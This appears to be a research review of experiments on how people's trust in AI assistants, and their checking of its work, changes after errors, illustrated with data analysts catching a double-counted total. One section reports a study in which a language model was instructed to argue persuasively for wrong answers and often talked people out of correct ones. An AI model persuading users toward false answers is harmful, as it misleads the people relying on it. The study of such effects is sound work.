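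Other experiments disagree about how the timing of an error affects stated trust. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, had 364 people look at 14 images with an AI classifier. Participants played either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. The classifier either made no mistakes or flagged one harmless image as dangerous, at the start, at the end or somewhere in between. Participants rated their trust once, after the last image, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last.

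A 2025 conference abstract published by the Berlin University Alliance likewise reports that people found an AI more trustworthy after an early error than after a late one, though the weight they gave its advice did not differ. Research by Antino Kim, described on Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* page, instead found that early errors did more damage.

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) offer a convincing explanation for such contradictions in *How Can I Trust You?*. Some researchers ask about trust once, at the end, when a late error is fresh and an early one has had time to fade. Others add up ratings taken throughout, so they capture the whole recovery from an early error but cut off the recovery from a late one. Suppose, for example, that participants give ten ratings, and that trust stands at 5, falls to 3 after an error, and then regains half a point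 per round until it is back at 5.

| Measure | Error just before the third rating | Error just before the tenth rating | Which error looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last rating | 5.0 | 3.0 | Late |
| Average of all ten | 4.5 | 4.8 | Early |
| Drop right after the error | 2.0 | 2.0 | Neither |

People in this example respond the same way to both errors, yet a researcher could report either result. In the experiment by Freel and colleagues, participants who saw the mistake first then saw 13 correct classifications before giving a rating, while those who saw it last saw none after it, so comparing the two groups measures recovery as much as the effect of timing.

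To avoid the problem, Ebinger and colleagues asked 40 people in a driving simulator about their trust eight times per drive. The car drove itself down a motorway while participants were free to watch videos, and it swerved hard into the next lane twice, either early or late in the drive. Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one. The difference is not statistically significant, but with 20 drivers in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a fairly large one. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from a 12-point larger drop after early failures to a 19-point larger drop after late ones.

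Eye-tracking glasses showed that drivers in the early-failure group watched the road more as soon as the car swerved and went back to their videos as soon as it drove normally again. Their stated trust took longer to recover. Trust and monitoring may therefore recover at different speeds, but the researchers caution that the gradual part of the change in monitoring may have been too small to detect.

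| Study | Effect on stated trust | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Kahr and colleagues (208 people, legal cases) | Fell after early and late errors | Reliance fell significantly only after early errors |
| Freel and colleagues (364 people, images) | Slightly lower at the end after a late error | Not measured |
| Berlin University Alliance (AI advice) | Lower after a late error | No difference in weight of advice |
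| Ebinger and colleagues (40 drivers) | Similar falls after early and late failures | Monitoring rose and fell back at once (early failures) |

These experiments give little reason to think that a late error lowers stated trust much more than an early one when researchers measure trust right after the error. The evidence that early errors reduce reliance more than late ones comes mainly from one experiment.

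### From one answer to the next

In 2023 research that Wang and colleagues draw on, Yang and colleagues describe trust as changing from moment to moment. In their account, failures affect trust more than successes do, and trust becomes more stable as experience accumulates. The Beta-Bernoulli benchmark has both features, so neither is by itself a sign of bias.

Trust in language models also seems to fall quickly after an error and recover slowly. In a study at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US research centre, people rated a language model's answers to trivia questions (PNNL, 2025). Their trust in the model dropped immediately after an error, then recovered much more slowly than their ratings of how reliable its answers were. Some said they continued to distrust the model even though its later answers were accurate. People may therefore accept that the current answer is right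 but still distrust the system because of an earlier error.

An error can also make the next decision worse. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that when people followed an AI and it did worse than they would have done alone, they trusted it less on the next task and made larger errors there. This happened even though the AI was better than people on average and trust generally rose as participants saw more accurate predictions. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the riskiest query for an analyst may be the one right after the double count, when she is most likely to discard a good answer.

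Settled trust becomes a problem if the assistant changes. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, the automation's initial reliability affected how much people trusted it, but their trust didn't follow later changes, even though they got immediate feedback on their performance. Kahr's 2025 dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, reports a similar anchoring effect, in which early experiences led to temporary over- or underreliance. People who knew a system well were more tolerant of its errors, which Kahr notes may not always be appropriate. An analyst who excuses a double count because the assistant has been fine for months may be right about its average performance but miss the first sign that the notes describing her tables are out of date.

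Expertise could make first impressions stronger. Wang and colleagues cite work by Nourani and colleagues in which people who knew the subject were more sensitive to their first impression of an AI than laypeople, who usually overestimated the AI. Data analysts know their tables well, so an early run of good or bad answers might affect them more than it affects the members of the public in most of these experiments.

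### Severe errors

An analyst learns the same thing about the assistant from the double count of order 103 whether the total goes into a rough note or a signed contract. A well-calibrated analyst would therefore check the assistant's work more closely after a severe error but lose no more trust in it than after a minor one, unless the severe error also reveals something new, such as a missing safeguard.

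Participants in Freel and colleagues' experiment reported less trust after a severe error than after a mild one. One participant wrote that the AI "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The researchers had first asked 117 other people to judge which false alarms were severe. Average trust was 3.03 in the high-severity groups and 3.27 in the low-severity ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, among people who saw a severe error on the last image. Those who saw a mild error on that image averaged 3.35.

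The averages for severity include people assigned to a high- or low-severity group who never saw a mistake. Without them, severity and timing each still had a significant effect (p = 0.043 and 0.047), but the evidence that late severe errors are especially harmful weakened (p = 0.08). The claim that people are less forgiving in military settings is also weaker than it looks, because the overall analysis found no significant effect of the setting. Relative to no error, a severe last-minute error lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military role and 0.55 in the social media role, and only the military drop was significant.

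Freel and colleagues didn't measure whether participants would have used the classifier less or checked it more. The ratings can't show whether participants mistakenly thought another error was more likely or were unwilling to risk lives on a tool that fails one time in 14. Some participants wanted a human to review every classification, which is reasonable when the stakes are high.

The baggage-screening experiment by Wang and colleagues did measure checking. In the main study, 280 people decided whether X-rayed bags contained objects such as guns or knives. The AI was right about the first 12 bags, wrong about the next three and right about the last 24. Its three errors were either false alarms or misses, and a missed weapon is the more dangerous mistake. Participants earned $0.15 for each correct decision and could open any bag to see for certain what was inside, but doing so delayed them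 by 10 seconds.

Agreement with the AI fell sharply during the three errors, at similar rates for false alarms and misses, and then returned to about its earlier level. Afterwards, people who had seen misses agreed with the AI slightly more than those who had seen false alarms, even though misses were the more severe errors and would be expected to lower agreement more.

Participants didn't check more during the more severe errors either. Their odds of opening a bag were 3.4 times as high for false alarms as for misses. Among people who could ask the AI to explain its result, requests rose during false alarms and fell during misses. Once the errors had stopped, the groups opened bags about equally often, and the odds of requesting an explanation were less than half what they had been before the errors.

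These groups probably differ for reasons other than severity. When the AI raised a false alarm, its explanation included a picture, such as the image with the suspicious area highlighted. When it missed a weapon, participants got only a one-line text report that it had found nothing. A person who can already see a gun the AI missed also has little need to open the bag, but it is harder to be sure that a suspicious shape is harmless. People may check more when the AI gives them something specific to inspect. If so, an analyst would be more likely to examine a strange extra category in a sales table than to notice that the assistant had left one out, even if the omission did more harm.

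Participants also rated the AI more favourably after the session than before it on most questions about trust. The researchers had told them it was 84.7% accurate, but it was right about 36 of the 39 bags, or 92%. Their higher trust may therefore have been justified, even though they had seen it make three blatant errors.

The driving experiment is the best evidence here that higher stakes can change trust, reliance and scrutiny together. Before the drives with failures, Ebinger and colleagues had everyone complete a low-risk drive in sunshine and then a high-risk one in heavy rain, with slight swerves and part of their payment apparently at stake. Average trust fell from 5.7 out of 7 in the low-risk drive to 3.8 in the high-risk one. The average number of times drivers took over control rose from 1.3 to 3.3, and the share of time they spent looking at the video fell from 42% to 27%. But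 the slight swerves were also evidence that the automation was less reliable, so these changes can't all be attributed to the stakes.

### Two analysts and one double count

Suppose two analysts, Ingrid and Ruth, use the same assistant and both start out believing it is right 90% of the time, as firmly as if they had each seen ten answers. The first answer Ingrid gets is the kitchen total that counts order 103 twice. Ruth gets the same wrong total after fifty answers that all seemed good. How differently they should react depends on how well Ruth checked those fifty answers.

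| Analyst | Chance of error before | Chance of error after |
|---|---|---|
| Ingrid, first answer | 10% | 18% |
| Ruth, if she verified all fifty | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Ruth, if a quick look at each would catch half of all errors | about 3% | about 6% |
| Ruth, if she checked none of them | 10% | 18% |

If Ruth never checked the assistant's answers, she has learned almost nothing about its reliability in two months and should react as Ingrid does, though she will probably feel she knows the assistant much better. If she did verify all fifty answers, the record is informative but less reassuring than it sounds. By the formula Lijo uses, fifty correct answers are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate as high as 5.8%. Including the double count raises that limit to about 9%.

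If the threshold for a full check is again a 15% chance of error, Ingrid should fully check her next answers, but Ruth shouldn't, provided she has verified her fifty answers. Both should now run the one-minute row count on every join.

What they are likely to do is less certain than what they should do, because none of the experiments above involved analysts checking queries.

| Prediction | Evidence |
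|---|---|
| Both report less trust right after the error | Supported in legal and driving tasks |
| Ingrid cuts back her use more than Ruth does | Supported by one legal experiment; the Berlin experiment found no effect of timing on reliance |
| Both soon return to their earlier level of use if later answers seem right | Supported within single sessions of legal and baggage tasks; extrapolation to weeks of work |
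| Both report less trust if the wrong total was costly | Supported for image classification, most clearly in a military role |
| A costly error makes them check more | Extrapolation; driving under higher risk points this way, baggage screening does not |
| Ruth was looking less carefully than Ingrid when the error arrived | Extrapolation from flight simulation |
| Both stop counting rows before their trust has recovered | Extrapolation from a small driving experiment |

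Some of the fifty answers that seemed good to Ruth may also be wrong in the same way, and they are already in other people's slides. Ingrid doesn't have this problem, and experiments on trust leave it out. If Ruth didn't verify the answers and 20 of them used joins, counting the rows in all 20 would take about 20 minutes. If she found three more double counts, she would have four wrong joins out of 21, and her estimated chance of an error in the next join would be 16%. She should then check every join in full, as Ingrid does.

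## Obvious errors and errors nobody notices

Ingrid and Ruth both found out that their kitchen total was wrong. Participants in most of the experiments described so far also found out about the errors, because the researchers showed them the correct answer or chose mistakes that were easy to see. Analysts often get no such help. An error that an analyst doesn't notice can't lower their trust, and they will remember the result as one more correct answer.

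### Two mistakes in one report

Suppose the assistant writes a quarterly report for the online shop. A footnote gives the share of subscribers who opened the newsletter as 104%. The next page gives sales of garden products as $600,000, when they were actually $500,000. Anyone who reads the footnote can tell it is wrong, but nobody will base a decision on it. The garden total is 20% too high but looks ordinary, and the shop will use it to decide how much stock to order for next spring.

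The error in the footnote has high salience, meaning that users easily notice it and recognise it as an error. The error in the garden total has high severity, meaning that it causes a lot of harm or loss. The footnote will probably affect the analyst's trust more, because she is likely to miss the error in the garden total. If she responded to errors according to the harm or loss they cause, the garden total would change her habits far more than the footnote.

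It is easy to confuse an error's salience with its severity because people tend to discover costly mistakes eventually. If a wrong sales figure leads a company to order too much garden furniture, someone will recheck the figure when the furniture is still unsold in September. Many of the errors an analyst knows about will therefore be severe, and she may conclude that their severity damaged her trust, even though an equally severe error that nobody traced did not affect it.

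*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports some evidence that both the severity and the obviousness of an error affect trust. In each of 40 trials, participants tried to recognise an image they had seen earlier, received a recommendation from an automated aid, chose again, and then rated their trust. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the final outcome was bad, which is an effect of severity. It also lowered trust slightly more when the participant's first choice had been right, perhaps because the aid's mistake was then more obvious, but this second effect was only marginally significant.

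### Blatant mistakes

A better way to isolate salience is to compare mistakes that are equally wrong but differ in how easy they are to spot. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman did this in two of the four experiments in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*. They call a mistake blatant, as the 104% is, if even people with limited expertise confidently recognise it as a mistake.

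1. In the first experiment, people avoided an algorithm that made blatant mistakes, but the effect was weaker when the researchers increased participants' expertise.
2. In the second, which involved estimating quantities, blatant mistakes put people off a predictive model more than equally large mistakes that were harder to spot.
3. The third directly replicated an influential study of algorithm aversion, and suggested that blatant mistakes contribute to the aversion found there.
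4. The fourth compared blatant and subtle mistakes by a large language model in a reasoning task, with the same result as the second.

In the second and fourth experiments, participants avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that had made the same one. Some apparent prejudice against machines may therefore be a dislike of advisors who make obvious mistakes. A statistical model can be more accurate than a person on average and still make more obvious mistakes. People would then avoid it even if they judged both by the same standard.

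The result on expertise makes sense if people judge an advisor by the answers they can assess. A novice can assess only the easiest ones, so a blatant mistake makes up a large part of what she knows about the algorithm. Someone with more expertise can also see that the algorithm gets difficult cases right. This is only one possible reading. Müller-Trede and colleagues' conference abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so we can't tell how many subtle errors would reduce trust as much as one blatant error.

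There is older evidence that distrust spreads from easy tasks to difficult ones. In two target-detection experiments published in 2006, people worked with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials than those whose aid failed only on difficult ones. As a result, they performed worse overall. It made little difference whether the aid missed a target or raised a false alarm.

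Anthis and colleagues cite similar work by Papenmeier and colleagues, in which people thought a model was less accurate if it made errors on tasks described as easy. But in Anthis and colleagues' own diagram experiment, bids were not significantly lower after failures on simple diagrams than after failures on complex ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly one cent higher after simple failures to three cents lower. Two extra errors lowered bids by two or three cents, so the experiment can't rule out a meaningful effect.

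The two findings also conflict less than they seem to. When an aid misses a target that is easy to see, its mistake is obvious, so the 2006 experiments varied the difficulty of the task together with how noticeable the aid's errors were. Anthis and colleagues, by contrast, think failures on simple and complex diagrams were about equally noticeable in their experiment. If people react mainly to how visibly wrong an answer is, the difficulty of the diagram shouldn't matter much.

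### From an obvious error to hidden ones

The analyst who sees 104% in a footnote has to decide what it implies about the garden total. Many people would reason like a participant in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), who watched a robot fail to steer around a stationary object and didn't think it could follow a moving object, because it had failed at a "much easier task".

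That inference works well for people, because those who do one task well tend to do related tasks well. There is also good reason to apply it to the report, since an assistant that prints 104% evidently didn't check its answer against an obvious limit and may not have checked the garden total against anything either. The two errors may also have the same cause. If the assistant counted newsletter opens instead of the subscribers who opened it, it made the same kind of mistake as when it counted order 103 twice, and any total that relies on a similar join is suspect.

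But a failure at something easy for humans may tell us little about harder tasks, because AI systems don't find the same things difficult as people do. Anthis and colleagues describe this as a jagged frontier. Systems that can summarise vast amounts of text have failed to count the letters in common words. The footnote could also have a cause unrelated to sales. If the subscriber list is out of date, the assistant divided a correct number of readers by too small a number of subscribers, and the garden total is no more suspect than before.

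The footnote should worry her only to the extent that impossible figures are more common in reports with a hidden error than in reports without one. Suppose one report in five contains a wrong total that looks plausible. If impossible figures appear in 10% of those reports and 5% of the others, seeing one raises the chance of a hidden error from 20% to 33%. If they appear in 5% of both, the chance stays at 20%. She could estimate these rates from old reports that someone has reconciled with the ledger, but it would be quicker to open the newsletter query and see where the 104% came from.

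Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can be comfortable with a tool that has odd abilities as long as they know what those abilities are. An analyst can accept an assistant that she knows is unreliable when one customer has many records. But if she knows only that it once printed 104%, she will probably trust all of its figures a little less, including the reliable ones.

Blatant errors are also the easiest for developers to remove. A simple rule can block any percentage of this kind above 100. If the developer repairs the join that produced the error, the other figures improve as well. If the rule only hides the number, the assistant is as likely as before to get the garden total wrong, but the analyst no longer sees the impossible percentage that would have warned her. The evidence from Müller-Trede and colleagues suggests that she will also rely on the assistant more.

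### Five conversations with an AI advisor

Researchers can study errors that people can't easily see by withholding outcome feedback, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did in two of the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. Students in an earlier test got only 47% of the questions right. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each, and answered again after each discussion. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the group. On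 the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many people it persuaded on the fifth question.

| Experiment | People advised by AI | Feedback after each question | Advisor always right before | Right half of the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations | 106 students | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
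| 3, conversations | 97 students | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | 140 US adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

People who received feedback were much less likely to follow an assistant that had been wrong before, but its past errors made no significant difference to people who received none. The third experiment is the strongest evidence for this because the researchers randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. The 48% for the consistently wrong assistant is higher than the 38% for the consistently right one, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

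In the third experiment, the last question was one the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence, and every assistant argued for the wrong answer. So 67% is the share of people who abandoned a correct answer because an assistant with a perfect record argued for the wrong one. Ruth would be in a similar position if she had verified fifty correct totals and then received one with a double count.

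Their choice may still have been reasonable. Across the study, 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Each person in this group had also just learned that two of their most confident answers were wrong and that the assistant had been right four times out of four. This feedback gave them good reason to trust the assistant, which led them to the wrong answer when it then made an error.

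In the first experiment, 61% of participants followed the assistant on the fifth question, which looks worse because they had seen it fail four times in a row and rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. But the researchers had picked the question participants were least sure about, where participants gave themselves roughly a 60% chance of being right. Under the Beta-Bernoulli benchmark, someone who initially expected the assistant to be right 90% of the time, and gave that belief the weight of ten answers, would still put its accuracy at 64% after four errors. That is slightly above their own chance of being right, so following the assistant is defensible. Someone who gave the same belief the weight of only two answers would put its accuracy at 30% and should have rejected its advice.

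### How reliance changed from question to question

Jones and colleagues also tracked how often people adopted the assistant's answer when it disagreed with them during the first four conversations. In the first experiment, where people received feedback, the share rose from 80% to 95% for the assistant that was always right. It fell from 77% to 54% for the one that was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% for the one that was always wrong. In the second experiment, where people received no feedback, the share did not change systematically for any of the assistants.

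In the third experiment, people who received feedback again relied more on the helpful assistant (from 74% to 90%) and less on the unhelpful one (from 61% to 42%), as expected, but neither trend was statistically significant. One group without feedback also followed the helpful assistant more, rising from 65% to 100%. However, the 100% figure is based on 18 conversations, and the share dropped to 38% on the final question, so this is weak evidence that people can recognise a good assistant without feedback.

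People relied heavily on the assistants from the start. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, 83% of people adopted the AI's answer the first time it disagreed with them, compared with 50% of those advised by another participant. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start out trusting language models and lose that trust when they see evidence of errors, rather than building it up over time. If the same is true of analysts, they will trust a new assistant by default until someone shows them a mistake.

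The fourth experiment also found that a good record helped the AI much more than it helped human advisors. The AI persuaded people 90% of the time after four correct answers and 55% after a mixed record, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisors. The human advisors often knew little about the topic and had to defend answers the researchers had given them. Their explanations may have been poor enough to undo the benefit of having been right.

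Participants who received no feedback still noticed some bad arguments. In the conversations before the last question of the third experiment, they adopted the assistant's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But after resisting several wrong answers, they were no more wary of the assistant on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to decide that the assistant was unreliable. An analyst might similarly replace an odd total with her own and think no more about where the odd one came from.

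This resistance depended on the conversation. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line message with the assistant's answer. Those who got no feedback adopted right and wrong answers at similar rates (25% and 32%) before the last question. Seeing the assistant's argument let people find fault with it, but also made the assistant more persuasive. On the last question, 42% of people who had a conversation adopted its wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw the one-line message. A written explanation attached to a sales total could plausibly have both effects.

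Having a firm opinion in advance also helped. From the data in all four experiments, the researchers estimated that an AI would talk 82% of people out of a correct answer if they were 50% confident in it, and 60% if they were 90% confident. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who described themselves as more expert in the subject were not. So an analyst who writes down roughly what she expects March sales to be before asking for the total may be better protected than one who relies on her years of experience.

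### How far these experiments apply to analysts

The evidence that people fail to adjust without feedback comes entirely from students at one US university, because the adults in the fourth experiment always received feedback. Everyone had only five short conversations in one session, and nobody earned anything for being right. An analyst whose name is on the report has more reason to be careful and has months to notice a pattern.

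The assistants also differed from data-analysis assistants. The researchers told them to be as persuasive as possible, even when the answer was false, so they kept arguing for false answers when participants objected. A data-analysis assistant has no instruction to defend a bad join. Hardly anyone would keep using an assistant that was wrong every time, but one that is wrong 15% of the time gives its users far fewer errors to notice.

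The two-answer format also made bad advice hard to recognise. Jones and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger, who asked people to guess the dates of historical events and gave them numerical advice. Those participants learned which advice was good without feedback, possibly because some of the guesses were absurd. Analysts also work with numbers, and if the assistant had put kitchen sales at $11,500 instead of $1,150, the analyst would probably have noticed. The failure to adjust without feedback should therefore apply mostly to modest errors.

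One study suggests that people's trust in an AI can fail to track its accuracy when they explore data. In *Guided By AI* (2024), people explored data in charts with suggestions from an AI, and 71% agreed or strongly agreed that they trusted the suggestions. Among 307 participants, there was no measurable link between the AI's accuracy and how much they said they trusted it (a correlation of 0.05).

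### Telling people to be sceptical

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested whether people notice when an AI gets worse, and whether a warning helps them. At Paderborn University and online, 131 people sorted 216 images into two categories, first alone and then, in a later session, with advice they believed came from an AI. Some classified geometric shapes by rules they had to work out from examples. Others judged whether pictures of faces and objects were real or AI-generated.

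The advice was right about 90% of the time in the first three blocks of 24 images. Its accuracy dropped to 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three blocks, then returned to 90% for the last three. Participants rated their trust and distrust five times during the task.

Trust fell and distrust rose after the advice deteriorated, and neither returned to its earlier level when the advice improved. Peters and Scharlau write the opposite in their abstract, but their results and conclusion both describe a fall in trust, as does Peters in Paderborn University's *AI study shows*. Performance, however, recovered. On a scale where 0 means guessing, participants scored about 2.0 with good advice, 1.3 or 1.4 with bad advice, and 2.0 again once it improved. They scored 0.95 when they worked alone. They apparently went back to using the advice as before, though they still said they trusted it less.

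The ratings didn't change noticeably after accuracy first dropped, from 90% to 75%. The researchers suggest that people may need to see many errors, or a long run of them, before they lose trust. But this was a weak test, because participants had seen only one block at 75% when they gave that rating, with about four more errors than usual. The result still suggests that analysts may not notice a moderate decline in an assistant's accuracy within a few dozen answers.

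These participants noticed the decline even though, as far as the researchers describe, they were told whether they were right only during practice. They could classify many of the images themselves, and by the worst block the advice was less accurate than a coin toss. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, however, discussed questions that they got right only about half of the time. The better people can judge the answers themselves, the less they seem to need outcome feedback. An analyst can judge a headline revenue figure much better than a total based on three unfamiliar tables.

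About half of the Paderborn participants read a sceptical version of the instructions, which told them that the AI's errors might be obvious to humans, that their intuition was a useful guide to the less obvious ones, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the advice. The rest read a more neutral version.

| Instructions | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice |
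|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 85% | 44% |
| Neutral | 86% | 46% |

The sceptical instructions made practically no difference to how often people accepted advice. An analysis that accounted for how well each person did alone found that people who read the instructions benefited slightly less from correct advice and were at most slightly better protected from wrong advice. This is what we would expect if a warning makes people a little more doubtful of everything without helping them tell which answers are wrong.

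The warning appeared only at the start, which may be part of the problem. Peters and Scharlau mention work by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen reduced overreliance. Metzger and colleagues found that a warning before the interaction did not change people's attitudes to a chatbot. For data work, a specific warning such as "This query joins orders to products, so check for repeated orders" seems more promising than a permanent general one such as "AI can make mistakes", because the analyst then knows where to look.

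### How many errors people catch

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often people notice different kinds of flaw in an AI's reasoning. Each of 800 online workers read one explanation of why the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was or wasn't morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had removed an important step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail.

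| Explanation | Share who reported an error | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 16% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 2.22 |

Missing steps were much harder to notice than contradictions or inventions, and they reduced trust less than half as much. Although 39% of people in the missing-step group reported an error, the true detection rate was probably lower, because 16% of people who read a sound explanation also reported one. If 16% of the missing-step group would have reported an error regardless, only about 28% of the rest noticed the gap. The researchers also asked participants directly whether the reasoning contained an error, and analysts get no such prompt when they open a report.

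The kitchen total is wrong because the assistant skipped the step of reducing the joined table to one row per order. Its explanation can still be internally consistent without that step. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common flaw in the unaltered reasoning of the AI models they examined, so people may most often encounter the errors they are worst at noticing.

Confident phrases such as "without doubt" reduced the odds that people reported an error by roughly 40% compared with neutral wording, but left their trust and their agreement with the AI's verdict about the same.

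### How an assistant comes to seem 98.5% accurate

An analyst who doesn't notice an error counts the answer as correct. The assistant's accuracy therefore appears to her to be:

apparent accuracy = 1 − error rate × share of errors noticed

Suppose 15% of an assistant's answers are wrong, and an analyst asks it 600 questions in six months. She checks a third of the answers properly and finds every error in them. She glances at the rest and notices one error in ten. Altogether, she notices 40% of the errors. In the next six months she is busier and only glances at the answers.

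| | First six months | Next six months |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 90 of 600 | 90 of 600 |
| Errors found by proper checks | 30 | 0 |
| Errors noticed at a glance | 6 | 9 |
| Share of errors noticed | 40% | 10% |
| Apparent accuracy | 94% | 98.5% |
| Actual accuracy | 85% | 85% |

Because the analyst checks less, the errors she notices have fallen from 36 to 9, and the assistant seems to have improved. If she trusts it more as a result, she has even less reason to go back to checking. She can keep that trust without ignoring any evidence she has seen.

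She could get into this position by trying to be sensible. If a proper check takes 9 minutes and an uncaught error wastes 120, checking is worthwhile when more than 7.5% of answers are wrong. The actual error rate is 15%, so she should check everything. But the apparent rate in the first six months is 6%, so she concludes that she can stop. Once she only glances at answers, 75% of them would have to be wrong before she noticed errors in 7.5% and started checking again.

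Her mistake is to divide by all 600 answers. In the first six months, she found 30 errors in the 200 answers she checked properly, so the correct error rate is 15%. She found only 6 errors in the 400 answers she glanced at, and including those answers made the assistant look far better than it was. She should estimate the error rate from the properly checked answers alone, provided she chose them at random. If she picked the ones that looked suspicious, the estimate would probably be too high.

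The problem is likely to be worst on difficult queries. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes two opposing effects of making a task harder. People may depend more on an automated aid because they find the task difficult, but they may also trust it less because they see it make more errors. When analysts don't notice the errors, only the first effect remains. They may then rely most on the assistant for complicated joins, which are hardest to check by eye.

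### Evidence for the cycle

The arithmetic shows how less checking can increase trust, but this becomes a cycle only if trust also reduces checking. The evidence that it does is mixed. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports an experiment in which 160 people matched pairs of faces with help from a recognition system that made two errors. Without its help, people who trusted the system and people who didn't did about equally well on the pairs it got wrong (on average, 1.55 and 1.57 correct out of 2). When they saw its wrong answers, those who trusted it got 1.06 right and the others 1.33.

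That fits the cycle, since people who trusted the system more accepted more errors. But only 30 people distrusted the system, the study included just two errors, and noticing the errors may have lowered people's trust, rather than the reverse. Peters and Scharlau similarly found that people with higher trust lost more from wrong advice, though they also gained more from correct advice. But Pyae's survey of chatbot users found no link between how much they trusted the answers and whether they said they double-checked them.

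Noticing an error may be enough to interrupt the cycle. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a system with an aid that identified faults, and varied how long they worked with the aid before it failed. The aid's failures affected people's trust and complacency more than its correct recommendations did. So an analyst may still be fairly responsive to an error after a long run of answers that seem right, but only if she finds out about it.

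### Where an analyst's feedback comes from

An analyst gets outcome feedback on only some of her answers. The finance team might reconcile the monthly revenue figure with the ledger but never check kitchen sales. Jones and colleagues also point out that real-world outcomes often have several causes. If a mistake in the sales total leads the shop to order too much garden furniture, staff could blame the surplus on a wet spring.

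Complaints are an even less reliable source, because people tend to complain about errors that hurt them. A manager will probably ask for a correction if a report understates her department's sales, but she may not look into it if the report overstates them by 20%. Double counting makes totals too high, so an analyst who relies on complaints is less likely to hear about it, even though it is one of the errors she most needs to know about. Treating a lack of complaints as evidence of accuracy repeats the mistake of counting every unchecked answer as correct.

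An analyst can learn how often the assistant is wrong by picking answers at random and checking them thoroughly, including ones that look fine. If the assistant is wrong 15% of the time, five random checks would find no errors 44% of the time, which could easily reassure her. Twenty checks would find none only about 4% of the time, but they would take three hours at nine minutes each.

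## What analysts and programmers do after an AI error

No known study has experimentally compared how working analysts check an AI assistant's work after learning of an error with how they check it after getting a correct result. Such an experiment would show directly how learning of an error changes analysts' checking. For example, a hundred analysts could use the same assistant for six weeks. In the second week, half would get a kitchen total that counts an order twice, and the finance team would tell them about it the next day. The rest would get the correct total. Researchers would then log every check that both groups make for the next month.

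Some of the closest studies of data work and programming observed people for an hour or two. The others followed people for days or months, but mostly collected their opinions of the AI and didn't record how they checked its work.

The missing experiment wouldn't have to be enormous. Ipeirotis and Zheng, who compared SQL users working with and without an assistant, calculated that they would have needed about 52 people per group to reliably detect the largest difference in checking they saw. They had ten per group, and usable recordings of only 11 people thinking aloud. At the $100 they paid each participant per session, one session with 104 people would cost $10,400 in fees. A six-week experiment would cost far more, unless a company ran it as part of its analysts' normal work. The researchers would then have to correct each wrong total before anybody acted on it, because errors in real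 reports could do serious damage.

### What analysts look at once they are suspicious

Gu and colleagues recorded what 22 professional analysts did in the minutes after they noticed a problem in analyses prepared by an AI assistant. The analysts used the assistant's written explanation, its code, and tables that they could search, sort and filter. They often started by working out what the assistant had done. Once they noticed something wrong, they turned to the data to check whether the results made sense.

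For a double count, that order is unhelpful. An analyst who starts with the procedure reads a list of steps that match what she asked for. The fault is easiest to see in the joined table, where order 103 appears twice. If she opens that table only when something already seems wrong, she may never open it. (Analysts didn't keep the two kinds of check strictly apart. They often used the tables to help them follow the procedure, and the code to help them understand the data.)

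An analyst who has learned about order 103 could therefore check answers better by looking at the joined table first. She might spend no more time on each answer than before, so a researcher who measured only time would conclude that she had learned nothing from the error.

Analysts also differ in what they check. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) summarises Gu and colleagues' finding that analysts who were comfortable with code examined it directly, while others preferred the written explanation or went back to the original data when they couldn't tell where an intermediate result came from. After the same error, one analyst might reread the query line by line and another might look up a few orders by hand. Researchers who logged only whether people opened the query would wrongly count the second analyst as careless.

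The shift that Gu and colleagues describe happened within a single analysis, so it doesn't show how long suspicion lasts. Analysts also couldn't ask the assistant follow-up questions, which is probably the first thing many would do at work. The researchers presented the requests as coming from an intern, which may have made the analysts more watchful than they would be with their own questions.

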